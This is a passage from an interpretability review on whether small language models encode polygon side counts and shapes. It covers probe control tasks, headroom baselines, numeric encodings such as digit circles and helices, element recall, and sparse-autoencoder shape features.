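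A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, while a probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang called the difference between a probe's two scores its selectivity. They argued that the linear probe gave better evidence about ELMo because its selectivity was higher, at 26.0 points compared with 4.5. ELMo's first layer had slightly higher accuracy than the second but lower selectivity, perhaps because the first layer made individual words easier to recognise.

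This comparison works because a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on its context. A polygon's side count, like the random labels, depends only on its name. With all six names in the training data, a probe would score equally well on the real counts and on random ones, so its selectivity would be about zero even if the model represented side counts very well. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) made a related criticism of control tasks, arguing that fixing one random label for each word produces an unnatural and fairly trivial task, for which the best possible probe would only memorise the labels.

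*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposed instead measuring how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. This accounts for how hard the labels are to learn, but it doesn't make up for having only six of them. Someone who knows that the side counts run from three to eight, but not their order, needs only log₂ 720 ≈ 9.5 more bits to know every label.

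Researchers still use control tasks, often in a more targeted form. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tested whether its probes of two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, were detecting only each activation's position in a chain of reasoning. It shuffled the labels among activations from the same position, which left any information about position intact. The real probes still scored higher than the controls, by an average of 0.28 AUC for one model and 0.26 for the other.

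The same idea would help with the "gon" problem. A researcher could shuffle the side counts only among the pentagon, hexagon, heptagon and octagon. A probe that relied on "gon" alone would score the same on all 24 arrangements, so it would no longer look better than chance. But with only 24 arrangements, the p-value can't fall below 1/24, or about 0.042.

### How high could the score have been?

*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) offers a general way to account for such shortcuts. The title refers to an R² of 0.6, which may be impressive or worthless depending on what simpler methods can achieve. (Pranjal Garg, an independent researcher, is not the Garg who wrote with Kleinberg and Peng about superposition.)

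Let T be the property that the probe predicts, I the full input to the model, and O some limited description of that input, such as its spelling. Garg defines a floor and a ceiling:

floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T)

Var(T) is how much the property varies overall. E[Var(T | O)] is how much it still varies, on average, among inputs with the same limited description. The floor is thus the best R² that anyone could reach from O alone, and the ceiling is the best that anyone could reach from the whole input. Garg calls the gap between them the headroom and expresses a probe's score as the share of the headroom that it covers:

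U = (R² of the probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

In one of Garg's examples, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) used ridge regression to predict the coordinates of named places from the activations of Llama-2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, all much too large to count as small. Garg estimated the floor without a language model, by fitting several kinds of predictor to counts of the two- to four-character strings in each name. For places around the world, this reached an R² of 0.61, while the probe of the 70-billion-parameter model reached 0.91. Garg set the ceiling to 1 because its true value was unknown. The probe therefore covered (0.91 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61) ≈ 0.77 of the headroom, which here is the variance that spelling couldn't explain.

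For places in New York City, the estimated floor was 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.37). The probes scored 0.22 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.36 for the largest. Some of the names contain a borough or a number, which may be all these probes detected. Garg notes that this fits a test in the original study, where probes did only slightly better than chance on boroughs left out of the training data.

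For polygons in a random split, the spelling identifies the name and the name fixes the side count. The floor and the ceiling are both 1, so there is no headroom and no probe score could be evidence of anything beyond the spelling. When the researcher leaves a shape out, the spelling of the other five is much less useful, which creates headroom. The crude "gon" rule from the table gives a rough floor of 0.38. A probe with an R² of 0.6 would then cover only (0.6 − 0.38) / (1 − 0.38) ≈ 0.35 of the headroom.

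This floor depends on a rule chosen by hand, and a cleverer use of spelling might raise it. Garg acknowledges the same weakness, noting that the floor is only as high as the best method tried so far, and that if it is too low, the probe looks better than it is. When no single description is obviously right, Garg recommends reporting several, each containing the one before. For polygon names, these could be the name's length, then its length and frequency, then its full spelling.

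### Names without numbers in them

Word frequency is a serious problem, because the names of polygons with more sides tend to be rarer. Suppose the names became steadily rarer in the order triangle, square, pentagon, hexagon, octagon, heptagon, and a model's activations encoded only how rare each name is. A straight-line fit would still predict the side counts of shapes left out of the fit with an R² of 0.67. Only 12 of the 720 possible assignments of side counts to names would score as well or better, giving a p-value of about 0.017. Leaving shapes out and shuffling labels would therefore both wrongly suggest that the model represents the number of sides.

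This kind of confusion may be common. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) examines how language models arrange activations for arithmetic and tests whether each pattern belongs to the probed concept or to a related one. Of the 1,330 cases with a clear answer, only 19% were patterns that belonged to the probed concept.

The embedding layer provides a partial check, because it comes before the model has processed the sentence. If a probe predicts missing shapes as well from the embedding as from layer 6, the layers in between have added nothing that improves its predictions. The embedding may still contain information about sides, because training adjusts it too.

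Names that the tokenizer splits into several tokens complicate this comparison. If "hexagon" and "heptagon" end in the same token, a probe on that token's embedding can't tell them apart. A few layers later, attention may have moved information from the first token to the last, and the probe's score will rise. But this would show only that the model had combined the word's tokens. A fairer baseline would give the probe the embeddings of all the tokens at once.

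The researcher could use names without number prefixes, such as "square", "rhombus" and "kite", to test whether a probe relies on Greek number prefixes. This would involve fitting the probe on the triangle and the four "gon" shapes, then checking whether it gives about four for each of the three names. The test is useful but limited, because all three shapes have four sides and a probe that gave about four for any unfamiliar word would pass. "Kite" could also refer to the toy. The researcher could also include unrelated words. A probe that gave about eight for "October", the tenth month, would probably be responding to the prefix.

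Descriptions such as "the outline of a stop sign" (eight sides in most countries), "one cell of a honeycomb" (six) and "half of a square cut along its diagonal" (three) can cover more side counts without naming the polygon they describe. If a probe fitted on polygon names also gave the right counts at the end of these phrases, its success would be much harder to explain by spelling or word frequency. A small model may fail this test because it doesn't connect stop signs with octagons, so the researcher should first ask the model how many sides each described shape has, and judge the probe only on the shapes for which the model answers correctly.

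## In what form are side counts and shapes encoded?

Researchers have not yet established how small models encode a polygon's side count. The closest research found that models with 6 to 8 billion parameters encode numerals such as "7" partly by the number's size and partly as positions around circles. Interventions suggest that the models use the circles for arithmetic. It is unclear whether the word "heptagon" produces a similar encoding. There is some evidence that a small model can match everyday nouns to outlines, but only after training that changed the model.

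### What each form predicts for a heptagon

A model could represent each side count with a separate direction. It would add a "six" direction at "hexagon" and an unrelated "seven" direction at "heptagon", so the heptagon's representation would be as far from the triangle's as from the hexagon's. Later layers could link each direction to the right number word, so the model could still answer every question about side counts correctly. But a probe fitted on the other five shapes could only predict their average side count for the heptagon.

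Alternatively, the counts could lie in order along a line, with the heptagon halfway between the hexagon and the octagon. If the line followed the logarithm of the count, so that equal steps represented equal ratios, the heptagon would be 54% of the way from the hexagon to the octagon. These two spacings would be hard to tell apart with only six polygons, because the numbers from three to eight have a correlation of 0.99 with their logarithms.

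The line could also bend, and a good score from a linear probe wouldn't rule that out. Suppose the six shapes lay evenly spaced on a half circle, from the triangle to the octagon. A linear probe tested on shapes left out of the fit would still reach an R² of 0.83. Its worst errors would be at the ends, where it would predict 4.1 sides for the triangle and 6.9 for the octagon.

A digit code would represent each decimal digit separately, with the ten digits arranged in a circle so that 9 is next to 0. The digits from 3 to 8 span exactly half of this circle, so for the common polygons a digit code looks the same as the half circle just described. The 12-sided dodecagon would distinguish the two codes. Its units digit is 2, so a digit code would place it next to the triangle on the units circle, while an ordered curve would place it beyond the octagon.

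The units circle is a periodic code, which repeats at a fixed interval. A code with a period of two would separate odd side counts from even ones, and a code with a period of five would represent a triangle and an octagon identically, because 3 and 8 differ by five.

| Form | Shapes closest to the heptagon | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|---|
| One direction per number | None, as all five are equally far | The shapes have no order |
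| Line or curve | Hexagon and octagon | The dodecagon lies beyond the octagon |
| Base-10 digits | Hexagon and octagon | The dodecagon is next to the triangle on the units circle |
| Period of two | Triangle and pentagon | Odd and even counts separate |
| Period of five | Triangle, hexagon and octagon | The triangle and the octagon coincide |

A model may combine several of these forms, since an activation is a sum of many parts. Finding one form doesn't rule out the others.

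### Digits around a circle

*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) starts from the mistakes models make in arithmetic. When adding 132, 238, 324 and 139, a model is more likely to answer 633 or 823, where only the hundreds or tens digit is wrong, than 831 or 834, which are closer to the correct sum of 833. When Llama 3 8B added seven numbers at a time, most of its errors were multiples of 10 or 100. A model that stored only the size of each number should tend to make small errors.

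Levy and Geva then fitted probes to the activations of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B for the numbers from 1 to 2,000, using 1,800 of them for fitting and 200 for testing. For a digit t in base b, the probe tries to map the activation to the point

(cos(2πt/b), sin(2πt/b))

on a circle. The angle of the resulting point gives the digit, and a number counts as correct only if every digit is right. In base 10, the probes recovered 91% of the test numbers from Llama and 92% from Mistral, averaged over all layers from the third onward. Base 5 came next, with 67% and 72%. No other base exceeded 16%, and treating the whole number as a single position on a circle of 2,000 points worked less than 1% of the time.

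Low bases are at a disadvantage in this comparison because a probe must predict every digit correctly, and a number near 2,000 has 11 digits in binary. But the number of digits can't explain the whole pattern. Numbers near 2,000 have four digits in bases 9, 10 and 11, and the probes scored at most 12% in bases 9 and 11.

To test whether Llama uses the circles, Levy and Geva gave it prompts such as "375+0=" and moved one digit's point to the opposite side of its circle. This should add five to a digit from zero to four and subtract five from a higher one, so changing the tens digit of 375 should give 325. The model gave exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, and came close in about half. A comparable change along a straight line gave the exact number less than 1% of the time. The circles evidently affect the output, but Levy and Geva had to multiply the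 reversed component by 19, the largest factor at which the model still answered with a number, so the altered activations were probably far from normal.

### The addition helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, combined a line with several circles. They recorded GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, as it processed the numbers from 0 to 360. The activations contained strong patterns that repeated every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. For numbers below 100, the direction of greatest variation also increased roughly in step with the number. The proposed formula for the activation at a number a is

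h(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

where C is a fitted matrix that converts the nine values in the brackets to a full activation. A line and one circle together trace a helix, like the thread of a screw, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call the combination of a line and four circles a generalised helix. They chose the period of 100 partly because people write numbers in base 10.

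A formula can fit activations well without capturing anything the model uses. To check this, the researchers ran GPT-J on a sum such as "a′ + b" and replaced the activation at a′ with the helix formula's output for a different number, a. They then measured how much the model's score for the answer a + b rose. The table compares the helix with the real activation for a, and with a version of that activation that keeps only the nine directions along which activations vary most. Each value is the best result across layers.

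| Task | Real activation | Helix | Nine main directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |
| Remainder of a ÷ 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| Find x if x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 |

For addition, nine values restored 86% of the effect of the full activation. A cubic-style curve built from powers of a, with the same number of terms, reached only 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no useful effect, so the formula doesn't work for just any arrangement. Removing the helix damaged addition about as much as removing the whole activation.

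The helix did less well on three of the other tasks, including the last, where the model only has to repeat *a*. That task probably resembles recalling a side count more than addition does. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that numbers may have structure that the helix misses.

They also traced how GPT-J adds. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last token. Feed-forward parts in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later feed-forward parts turn it into an answer. The researchers call this the "Clock" algorithm because adding numbers on a circle is like turning a clock hand. They could not isolate the step that combines the two helices. Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia-6.9B also use helices, although the helix for the sum accounts for less of Llama's behaviour.

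If polygon names had the same encoding, the relative sizes of the circles would determine which polygons were closest to the heptagon. With four circles of equal size and a weak line, the heptagon would be slightly closer to the pentagon than to the hexagon, because seven and five are both odd. In GPT-J the circles with longer periods are larger, which brings consecutive numbers closer together again.

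All three models are larger than the small models considered here, but Kantamneni and Tegmark cite Zhou and colleagues, who found that periodic components were critical for addition in a fine-tuned version of GPT-2. This makes a similar code in small models plausible, though a model trained on addition is more likely to develop one than a model trained only on ordinary text.

### Number size

A model could also encode how large a number is without encoding its digits. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, fitted linear probes to the logarithms of numerals in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For Mistral 7B, half of the predictions were within 2.3% of the true number on short artificial questions, and within 19% on numerals in scientific papers. Seven and eight differ by about 14%, so a probe as accurate as on the artificial questions could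 usually tell them apart, but one as accurate as on the scientific papers often could not.

The same models often failed to report information that linear probes could recover from their activations. When asked which of two numbers was larger, with one in scientific notation (such as 5.7 × 10² or 580), the models were right only 50% to 70% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. A linear probe on the activations at the end of the question was right 94% to 99% of the time, depending on the model. Some of the models' errors came from the prompt, which included one worked example. Llama-2-7B and Mistral 7B almost always chose the second number, apparently in imitation of that example. Still, the probe results clearly show that a model can answer wrongly even when the information is present in its activations. Yuchi and colleagues didn't change the activations while the models answered, so they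 could not tell whether the models use the directions identified with the probes.

In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) compared how models encode number size with how they encode other ordered properties, such as a table cell's column. Their models included Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B, which are within or at the limit of the small range, and the larger Gemma-2-9B. For each value of a property, they averaged the activations, and then counted how many directions they needed to account for 90% of the variation among the averages.

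One direction was enough for table columns in all three models. Number size needed four or five directions and showed no clear order along them. A linear probe still predicted size to some extent, with an R² of 0.54 for Gemma-2-2B and 0.69 for Qwen3-4B. A linear probe can therefore predict a quantity even when its values aren't clearly ordered in the model.

This result provides little evidence about the numbers from three to eight, because Bassi and Tomar measured size by powers of ten, which puts every number from 1 to 9 in the same class. Their samples also came from web text, where numbers appear as dates, prices and much else. Part of the disorder may come from these different uses.

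A single dominant direction doesn't prove that values lie in order along a line, either. The depth of nested brackets also passed the 90% test, but in one layer of Gemma-2-2B the averages for depths 2 to 10 pointed in nearly the same direction, while the average for depth 0 was separate from them. The main direction may mostly distinguish no brackets from some brackets.

The test would be easy to run on polygon names. If six averages were equally far from one another, they would vary equally in five directions, and a researcher would need all five to capture 90% of the variation. If the averages lay on a straight line, one direction would be enough. Based on four tasks, Bassi and Tomar tentatively suggest that tidy lines appear when a model can work out the value from the token itself, and untidy arrangements when it has to extract meaning. Polygon names fit both descriptions, because the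 token determines the number of sides, but the model must have learned what the word means.

They also swapped the three main directions between tokens with different values. For table columns in Gemma-2-2B, this reduced the probe's accuracy from 92% to 18%, while swapping three random directions had almost no effect. The swap shows which directions hold the information the probe uses, but they did not check whether it changed the model's own output.

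### From a numeral to a name

The digit circles, the helix and the size probes all come from numbers written in the text, where a numeral's token identifies the number directly. A model reading "heptagon" would have to retrieve the number seven from its parameters, and it might not do so until a later word makes it relevant. It could also store the count in a form unrelated to the one it uses for numerals.

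In a small experiment, Levy and Geva took probes they had fitted on numerals and applied them to the words "zero" to "fifty" in Llama 3 8B. At the best layer, the probes recovered 68.6% of the numbers, so the model converts many number words to something close to its code for numerals. This may not extend to shape names, because "seven" is another way of writing 7, while having seven sides is only one property of a heptagon.

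Testing the same probes on shape names would avoid the main weakness of a probe fitted on six polygons, because their weights would already be fixed by the numerals and could not adapt to the names. A probe guessing at random among the ten digits would get four or more of the six counts right only about once in 800 attempts. Even if the probes succeeded, the problem of the Greek prefixes would remain.

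Failure would be harder to interpret, because a numeral probe could miss the side count at "heptagon" even if the model encoded both along a shared direction. A probe that Yuchi and colleagues fitted on ordinary decimals had an R² of only 0.56 on scientific notation, and the reverse test gave 0.34. Yet a single probe fitted on both notations exceeded 0.998, so the notations did share a direction for size that the probes fitted on one notation had not found.

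Chemical elements are a closer parallel to polygons than written numbers are. Each element has a name and a whole-number property that a model has to recall, its atomic number (12 for magnesium, for example). Lei and Cooper (2025), in *The Representation and Recall of Interwoven Structured Knowledge in LLMs*, studied the first 50 elements in Llama models, including ones with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

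Lei and Cooper gave a model prompts about an element's atomic number and tried to read the element's group (its column in the periodic table) from the activations at the last token with a linear probe. In the early and middle layers, the probe did as well on these prompts as on prompts that asked for the group. In later layers, it did noticeably worse on the atomic-number prompts. They conclude that middle layers recall related properties even when the prompt doesn't ask for them, and that later layers mainly serve to predict the next word.

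The probe's score also depended on the form of the prompt. It fell in the later layers after a question such as "What is the group of Mg?", where the next word is likely to be "The". It fell less after an unfinished statement, where the next word is the answer itself. The fall was larger in smaller models.

If polygons behave the same way, a side count should be readable in the middle layers even after "She drew the heptagon", and should fade in later layers unless the rest of the sentence requires it. A study of a small model should then concentrate on the middle layers. However, the evidence that models recall facts the prompt doesn't call for has a weakness. Each element appeared in 11 prompts with the same meaning, so if the test data included elements from the fitting data, the probe could have succeeded by recognising names.

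Lei and Cooper's intervention avoids that weakness. They proposed several geometric arrangements of the elements and fitted each one to the activations of the 70-billion-parameter model at layer 20. To test an arrangement, they predicted a chosen element's activation from its position in the arrangement and the other elements' activations. They inserted this prediction after "In the periodic table, the atomic number of element" and let the model continue without ever processing the chosen element's name.

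| Arrangement | Answers within 2 of the true number | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Line by atomic number | 38% | 0.89 |
| Spiral by atomic number and group | 70% | 0.76 |
| Spiral that widens as the number increases | 72% | 0.82 |
| Line with the atomic numbers shuffled | 10% | 0.01 |
| Spiral with the angles shuffled | 20% | 0.64 |

The model gave sensible numbers for elements whose activations it never received, so the arrangement of the other elements' activations must carry information about order. The evidence for a spiral is weaker. Spirals put more answers within 2 of the true number, but the plain line had the highest R². Lei and Cooper prefer to count answers within 2 because the model's vectors for numbers are similar only when the numbers are close, so the size of a large error means little. In a further test, the prompt was about numbers and didn't mention elements, yet the widening spiral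 still put 48% of answers within 2. Some of its success may therefore come from how the model encodes numbers in general.

The same intervention could work for polygons, by calculating where a heptagon should lie from the other five shapes and checking whether the model continues with "seven". The 50 elements provide plenty of data for fitting an arrangement, but five polygons provide very little, so only a line or a simple curve would be worth testing, not a spiral with several adjustable dimensions.

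### Outlines of everyday things

A model might have information about what a shape looks like as well as how many sides it has. In *The Missing Root*, Magnan and Kozlowski (2026) adapted the small model Qwen3-1.7B to produce two-dimensional outlines from nouns. They report that it produced accurate outlines for words that were not in its shape training, such as "croissant" and "umbrella", and attribute this to shape information already present in the original model.

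Magnan and Kozlowski labelled 2,840 nouns by hand with about 50 basic silhouettes, such as discs, rods, crescents and triangles. A separate network compressed each silhouette to 32 numbers. To produce an outline for a new noun, the adapted model compares its internal vector for that noun with its vectors for the labelled nouns, then blends the silhouettes of the most similar ones and adds a small correction. For example, it produces a crescent for "croissant" if its vector for that word resembles its vectors for other crescent-shaped things.

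The score is the area the produced and correct outlines share, divided by the total area they cover. It averaged 0.91 on training nouns and 0.79 on 32 held-out nouns. The nearest basic silhouette was correct for 98% of the training nouns and 74% of the held-out nouns.

Even a wrong outline overlaps the right one, so these scores need a baseline. The model still averaged 0.63 on three further shapes, including a heart and a spoon, that had no counterpart among the silhouettes. Wrong outlines can score especially high against polygons with many sides. A disc drawn through the corners of a regular octagon would score 0.90, so a high overlap wouldn't show that a model distinguishes an octagon from a circle.

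Whether the original Qwen3-1.7B already had the shape information depends on what the training changed. Magnan and Kozlowski added a second, narrower set of layers alongside Qwen's own, with 4.4% as many parameters as Qwen. They adjusted only the added parts for the first 8,000 training steps. For the remaining 12,000, they also adjusted Qwen's 28 layers by much smaller amounts, partly to reduce errors in the predicted outlines. By the end, the adapted model's top prediction for the next word in ordinary text matched the original's only 70% of the time.

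The results on new nouns are still hard to explain without some earlier knowledge. The training never paired "croissant" with an outline, and the researchers removed every longer phrase that contained one of the test nouns. The connection between croissants and crescents probably comes from Qwen's original training on text, but it need not be knowledge of shape. If the labelled list contained similar objects with the same silhouette, a resemblance in topic or use would also lead to the right outline. Magnan and Kozlowski tried to limit this by drawing the nouns for each silhouette from unrelated subjects. The discs, for example, include a plate, a metal washer and a hockey puck.

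They report outline scores only for the finished model. A score from step 8,000, before Qwen's own layers began to change, would have helped separate what the model already had from what training added. A simple comparison of the original word vectors would also have shown how much of the scores similarity in topic could explain.

Magnan and Kozlowski also erased the outlines and positions just before the model answered questions about a scene. Overall accuracy fell from 71% to 38%, and the model could no longer name any object by its shape. The adapted model therefore relies on the added outlines, but this test provides no evidence about whether the original model represented shapes.

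### Does geometric knowledge fail to emerge from text?

*NoReGeo*, the set of coordinate problems on which small text models often scored near chance, seems to support the opposite view. Abdullaeva and colleagues conclude that image encoders, the networks that convert pictures to vectors, contain geometric knowledge, but that this knowledge does not naturally emerge in language models under current training. They add that fine-tuning (further training on a particular task) does not produce it alone.

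The first half of this conclusion has direct support. The researchers fitted linear probes to the image encoder CLIP, using 10,000 pictures for each of eight yes-or-no tasks, such as whether three points lie on one line. With the encoder unchanged, the probes averaged 92.6% on complete drawings, but scored only 68% on judging whether lines are perpendicular. Probes fitted on pictures that showed only the points, without connecting lines, averaged 72.9%. The paper is too generous in calling the unchanged encoder almost perfect, but the encoder clearly contains the information needed for most tasks.

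The claim about language models has much weaker support, because Abdullaeva and colleagues only scored the text models' answers and did not probe their activations. The mixed-notation comparisons above show how much less accurate answers can be than a probe. The paper also reports fine-tuning results only for image encoders, where fine-tuning raised the average on complete drawings from 92.6% to 97.4%. It lists the effects of fine-tuning among its plans for future work.

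The two studies are therefore compatible, since a model could have learned from text that coins are round and still be unable to work out from coordinates whether two lines are perpendicular. Neither study tests whether a model represents how many sides a named polygon has.

A more direct test would leave Qwen3-1.7B unchanged and fit a linear probe from its activations at a noun to the 32 numbers that describe the noun's outline. The probe would then be tested on nouns from subjects absent from the fitting data and compared with the same probe on an untrained copy of the model. For polygons, the score should count corners instead of measuring overlap, because a circle overlaps an octagon enough to be scored as one.

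## Do single features stand for triangles and polygons?

Researchers have found features in small models that respond to words about shapes or make the model more likely to produce them. Nobody appears to have shown that any of these features represents a triangle as a three-sided figure rather than just as a word or topic. Studying single features may also miss such a representation, because a model can spread one property over several features.

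### How a sparse autoencoder works

A probe can only find a property that the researcher has labelled in advance, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It learns a large dictionary of directions from millions of activations, then rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of those directions.

For an activation x, a part called the encoder computes a strength for each dictionary entry i:

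zᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·x + bᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a learned vector, bᵢ is a learned constant, and ReLU turns negative values into zero. Another part, the decoder, rebuilds the activation from the strengths:

x̂ = c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

where dᵢ is the dictionary vector of entry i, c is a constant vector and m is the number of entries. Each entry is a feature. If " triangle" had a strength of 3 on a triangle feature, 1 on a noun feature and zero on everything else, the decoder would return c, plus three times the triangle vector, plus the noun vector.

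Training adjusts all these numbers to minimise the average, over many tokens, of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The squared distance between x and x̂ measures the reconstruction error. The sum of the strengths is a penalty that pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets how much accuracy the autoencoder gives up to have fewer active features. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, write the penalty as the number of active features, which is a more direct statement of this aim, but training makes small adjustments and so in practice needs a penalty that changes smoothly. The dictionary vectors usually have a fixed length of 1, because otherwise the autoencoder could lower the penalty by shrinking every strength and lengthening every vector to match.

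For GPT-2 small, Neuronpedia shows autoencoders whose dictionaries each have 24,576 entries, 32 times as many as there are numbers in an activation. They come from Bloom (2024), *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*. Bloom later found a coding error in a technique for reviving features that never become active, but judged after further tests that the autoencoders were still "quite good". For layer 12 of the small model Gemma-2-2B, Neuronpedia shows a dictionary of about 16,000 entries, of which about 82 are active on an average token.

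The penalty also shrinks feature values and sets weak ones to zero. Suppose an activation contains a property with strength s, along a direction at right angles to all the others. The value of z that minimises (s − z)² + λz is s − λ/2, or zero if s is below λ/2. With λ = 1, a strength of 3 becomes 2.5 and a strength of 0.4 becomes zero. A faint "three-sided" component could therefore be missing from the features even if a linear probe could read it.

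The autoencoder that Neuronpedia shows for the larger Gemma-2-9B uses a different rule, JumpReLU, which sets strengths below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* that the assumptions in each design bias it towards detecting only some of a model's concepts. So if one dictionary had no side-count feature, that would be weak evidence that the model doesn't represent side counts.

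### Shape features in a public catalogue

A feature can respond to one word and promote another. For example, it might respond to " isosceles" and promote " triangle". The encoder vector eᵢ determines which tokens activate the feature, and the dictionary vector dᵢ determines what the feature adds to the model's activation, and so which next words it makes more likely.

Neuronpedia computes a feature's list of promoted tokens using only the feature's dictionary vector and the model's output table, ignoring the layers in between. The list is therefore not evidence about which texts activate the feature.

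Language models write the labels meant to describe what activates a feature, working from sample tokens and how strongly the feature activates on each, so a label is a guess that still needs testing. For example, one feature at layer 24 of Gemma-2-2B has three labels on Neuronpedia. One mentions mechanics and geometry, another mentions mathematical symbols and expressions, and the third mentions angles.

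The table gives five entries that concern shapes.

| Model, layer and feature number | Machine-written label | Some of the tokens it promotes most | How often it is active |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, layer 0, 7605 | references to shapes or forms | " shape", " shapes", " form" | 1 token in 4,800 |
| GPT-2 small, layer 2, 2623 | locations or places named "Square" | " Enix", " Square", "pants" | 1 token in 12,500 |
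| GPT-2 small, layer 5, 22019 | polygon or geometric shape descriptors | " shaped", " triangular", " oval" | 1 token in 1,500 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 16, 6874 | Geometry (angles and triangles) | "StoryboardSegue", " triangle", " Perimeter" | 1 token in 230 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 41, 6496 | geometric concepts related to polygons and their properties | " triangle", " sides", " equilateral" | 1 token in 120 |

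The feature at layer 0 of GPT-2 small can respond only to the word "shape" itself, because the activation there is just the token's embedding and position. At the same position, the word would activate the feature equally in "the shape of a triangle" and "she is in good shape". The high score Neuronpedia gives the feature for promoting " shape" is expected, because GPT-2 also uses its embedding table to predict tokens. A vector that resembles the embedding of " shape" therefore raises that token's score.

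At layer 2, the "Square" feature promotes words that often follow "Square" in names. The list on Neuronpedia includes " Enix" (Square Enix is a video game company), "pants" (from the cartoon character SpongeBob SquarePants) and " Mile" (the Square Mile is London's financial district). The entry closest to geometry is " Feet", as in "Square Feet". Nothing in the list concerns four equal sides, so the feature probably has little to do with the shape, despite its label.

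The layer 5 feature is a better candidate for a shape feature, but "polygon" in its label is too narrow. Its ten most promoted tokens on Neuronpedia include " oval" and " spherical", which don't describe polygons. A different language model labelled the same feature "descriptive terms for geometric shapes", which fits the list better. At layer 7, Neuronpedia has a feature with a label about rectangles, triangles, circles and ellipses, which also promotes " shaped" and " triangular". The two features may reflect the same information, since the residual stream carries earlier content forward.

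In Gemma-2-2B, the layer 16 feature promotes " triangle" and " triangles", but on Neuronpedia both rank below "StoryboardSegue", a name from Apple's tools for writing apps. "StoryboardSegue" is probably noise. Features in the middle of a model may affect the output mainly through later layers, which the list of promoted tokens doesn't account for. The model also has features about angles at layer 6, on Neuronpedia, and at layer 12.

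The Gemma-2-9B feature has the clearest list of promoted tokens, but the model is more than twice the size of the largest small models. All ten of the feature's most promoted tokens on Neuronpedia concern geometry, including " inscribed", " angles" and " congruent". The feature is in layer 41, the last of the model's 42 layers, so it affects the output directly. However, it is active on about 1 token in 120, which is much more often than ordinary text mentions polygons, so it probably responds to mathematical writing more generally.

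None of these five features has a number word among its most promoted tokens. Only the Gemma-2-9B feature promotes " sides", and it also promotes words about triangles and general terms such as " angles". This isn't strong evidence against side-count features, because later layers could convert a triangle feature into "three" when the sentence requires it, and other features in the same dictionaries may behave differently. But the catalogue entries alone do not show that any feature links triangles to the number three.

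### Testing a feature on phrases

A researcher can test whether a feature responds to a shape or to its name by using phrases that contain only one of them. "A three-sided figure" describes a triangle without naming it, while "a love triangle" and "Times Square" contain the names of shapes but don't refer to the shapes themselves.

The strengths in this table are invented to show how such a test works. Each is the highest strength an imaginary polygon feature reaches on any token in the phrase.

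| Phrase | Does it describe a polygon? | Strength (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| a right-angled triangle | Yes | 6.1 |
| a square tile | Yes | 5.2 |
| a regular hexagon | Yes | 4.4 |
| a three-sided figure | Yes | 0 |
| the outline of a stop sign | Yes | 0 |
| a love triangle | No | 4.9 |
| a crowd in Times Square | No | 2.1 |
| three-sided talks | No | 0 |
| a long silence | No | 0 |
| a bowl of soup | No | 0 |

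Precision is the share of activating phrases that describe a polygon. Five phrases activate the feature and three of them describe polygons, so its precision is 60%. Recall is the share of polygon phrases that activate the feature. Three of the five polygon phrases do, so its recall is also 60%.

A search for the words "triangle", "square" and "hexagon" would pick out the same five phrases as the imaginary feature and get the same scores. If the feature also responded to "a three-sided figure" and "the outline of a stop sign", its recall would rise to 100% and its precision to 71%, and a list of polygon names could no longer explain its behaviour.

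Both scores depend on the activation threshold and the mix of phrases, which the researcher should choose before looking at the results. Counting the feature as active only above a strength of 5 would raise its precision to 100% and lower its recall to 40%. A feature that responds to the word "triangle" in any sense would have perfect precision in a geometry textbook that never mentions love triangles.

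GPT-2 reads from left to right, so its activations at "triangle" could reflect the figurative meaning in "a love triangle" but not in "a triangle of jealous lovers", where the clue comes after the word. GPT-2 also has different tokens for " Square" and " square", so a feature could distinguish Times Square from a square tile by the capital letter alone. A heading such as "How to Draw a Square", where the capitalized word means the shape, would test for this.

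A feature that passed would still only distinguish polygons from other things. To stand for triangles, it would also have to stay inactive on squares and hexagons. To represent having three sides, it should respond to "a three-sided figure" but stay inactive on "a four-sided figure", and also on "a trio" and "three apples", which involve the number but no shape.

An untrained copy of the model would again be a useful baseline, because autoencoders can produce features with plausible labels even from a network with random weights. It would not be surprising to find a feature for the word "triangle" in the untrained copy, but one that links "triangle" with "three-sided figure" would be much harder to find.

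### Features that follow words

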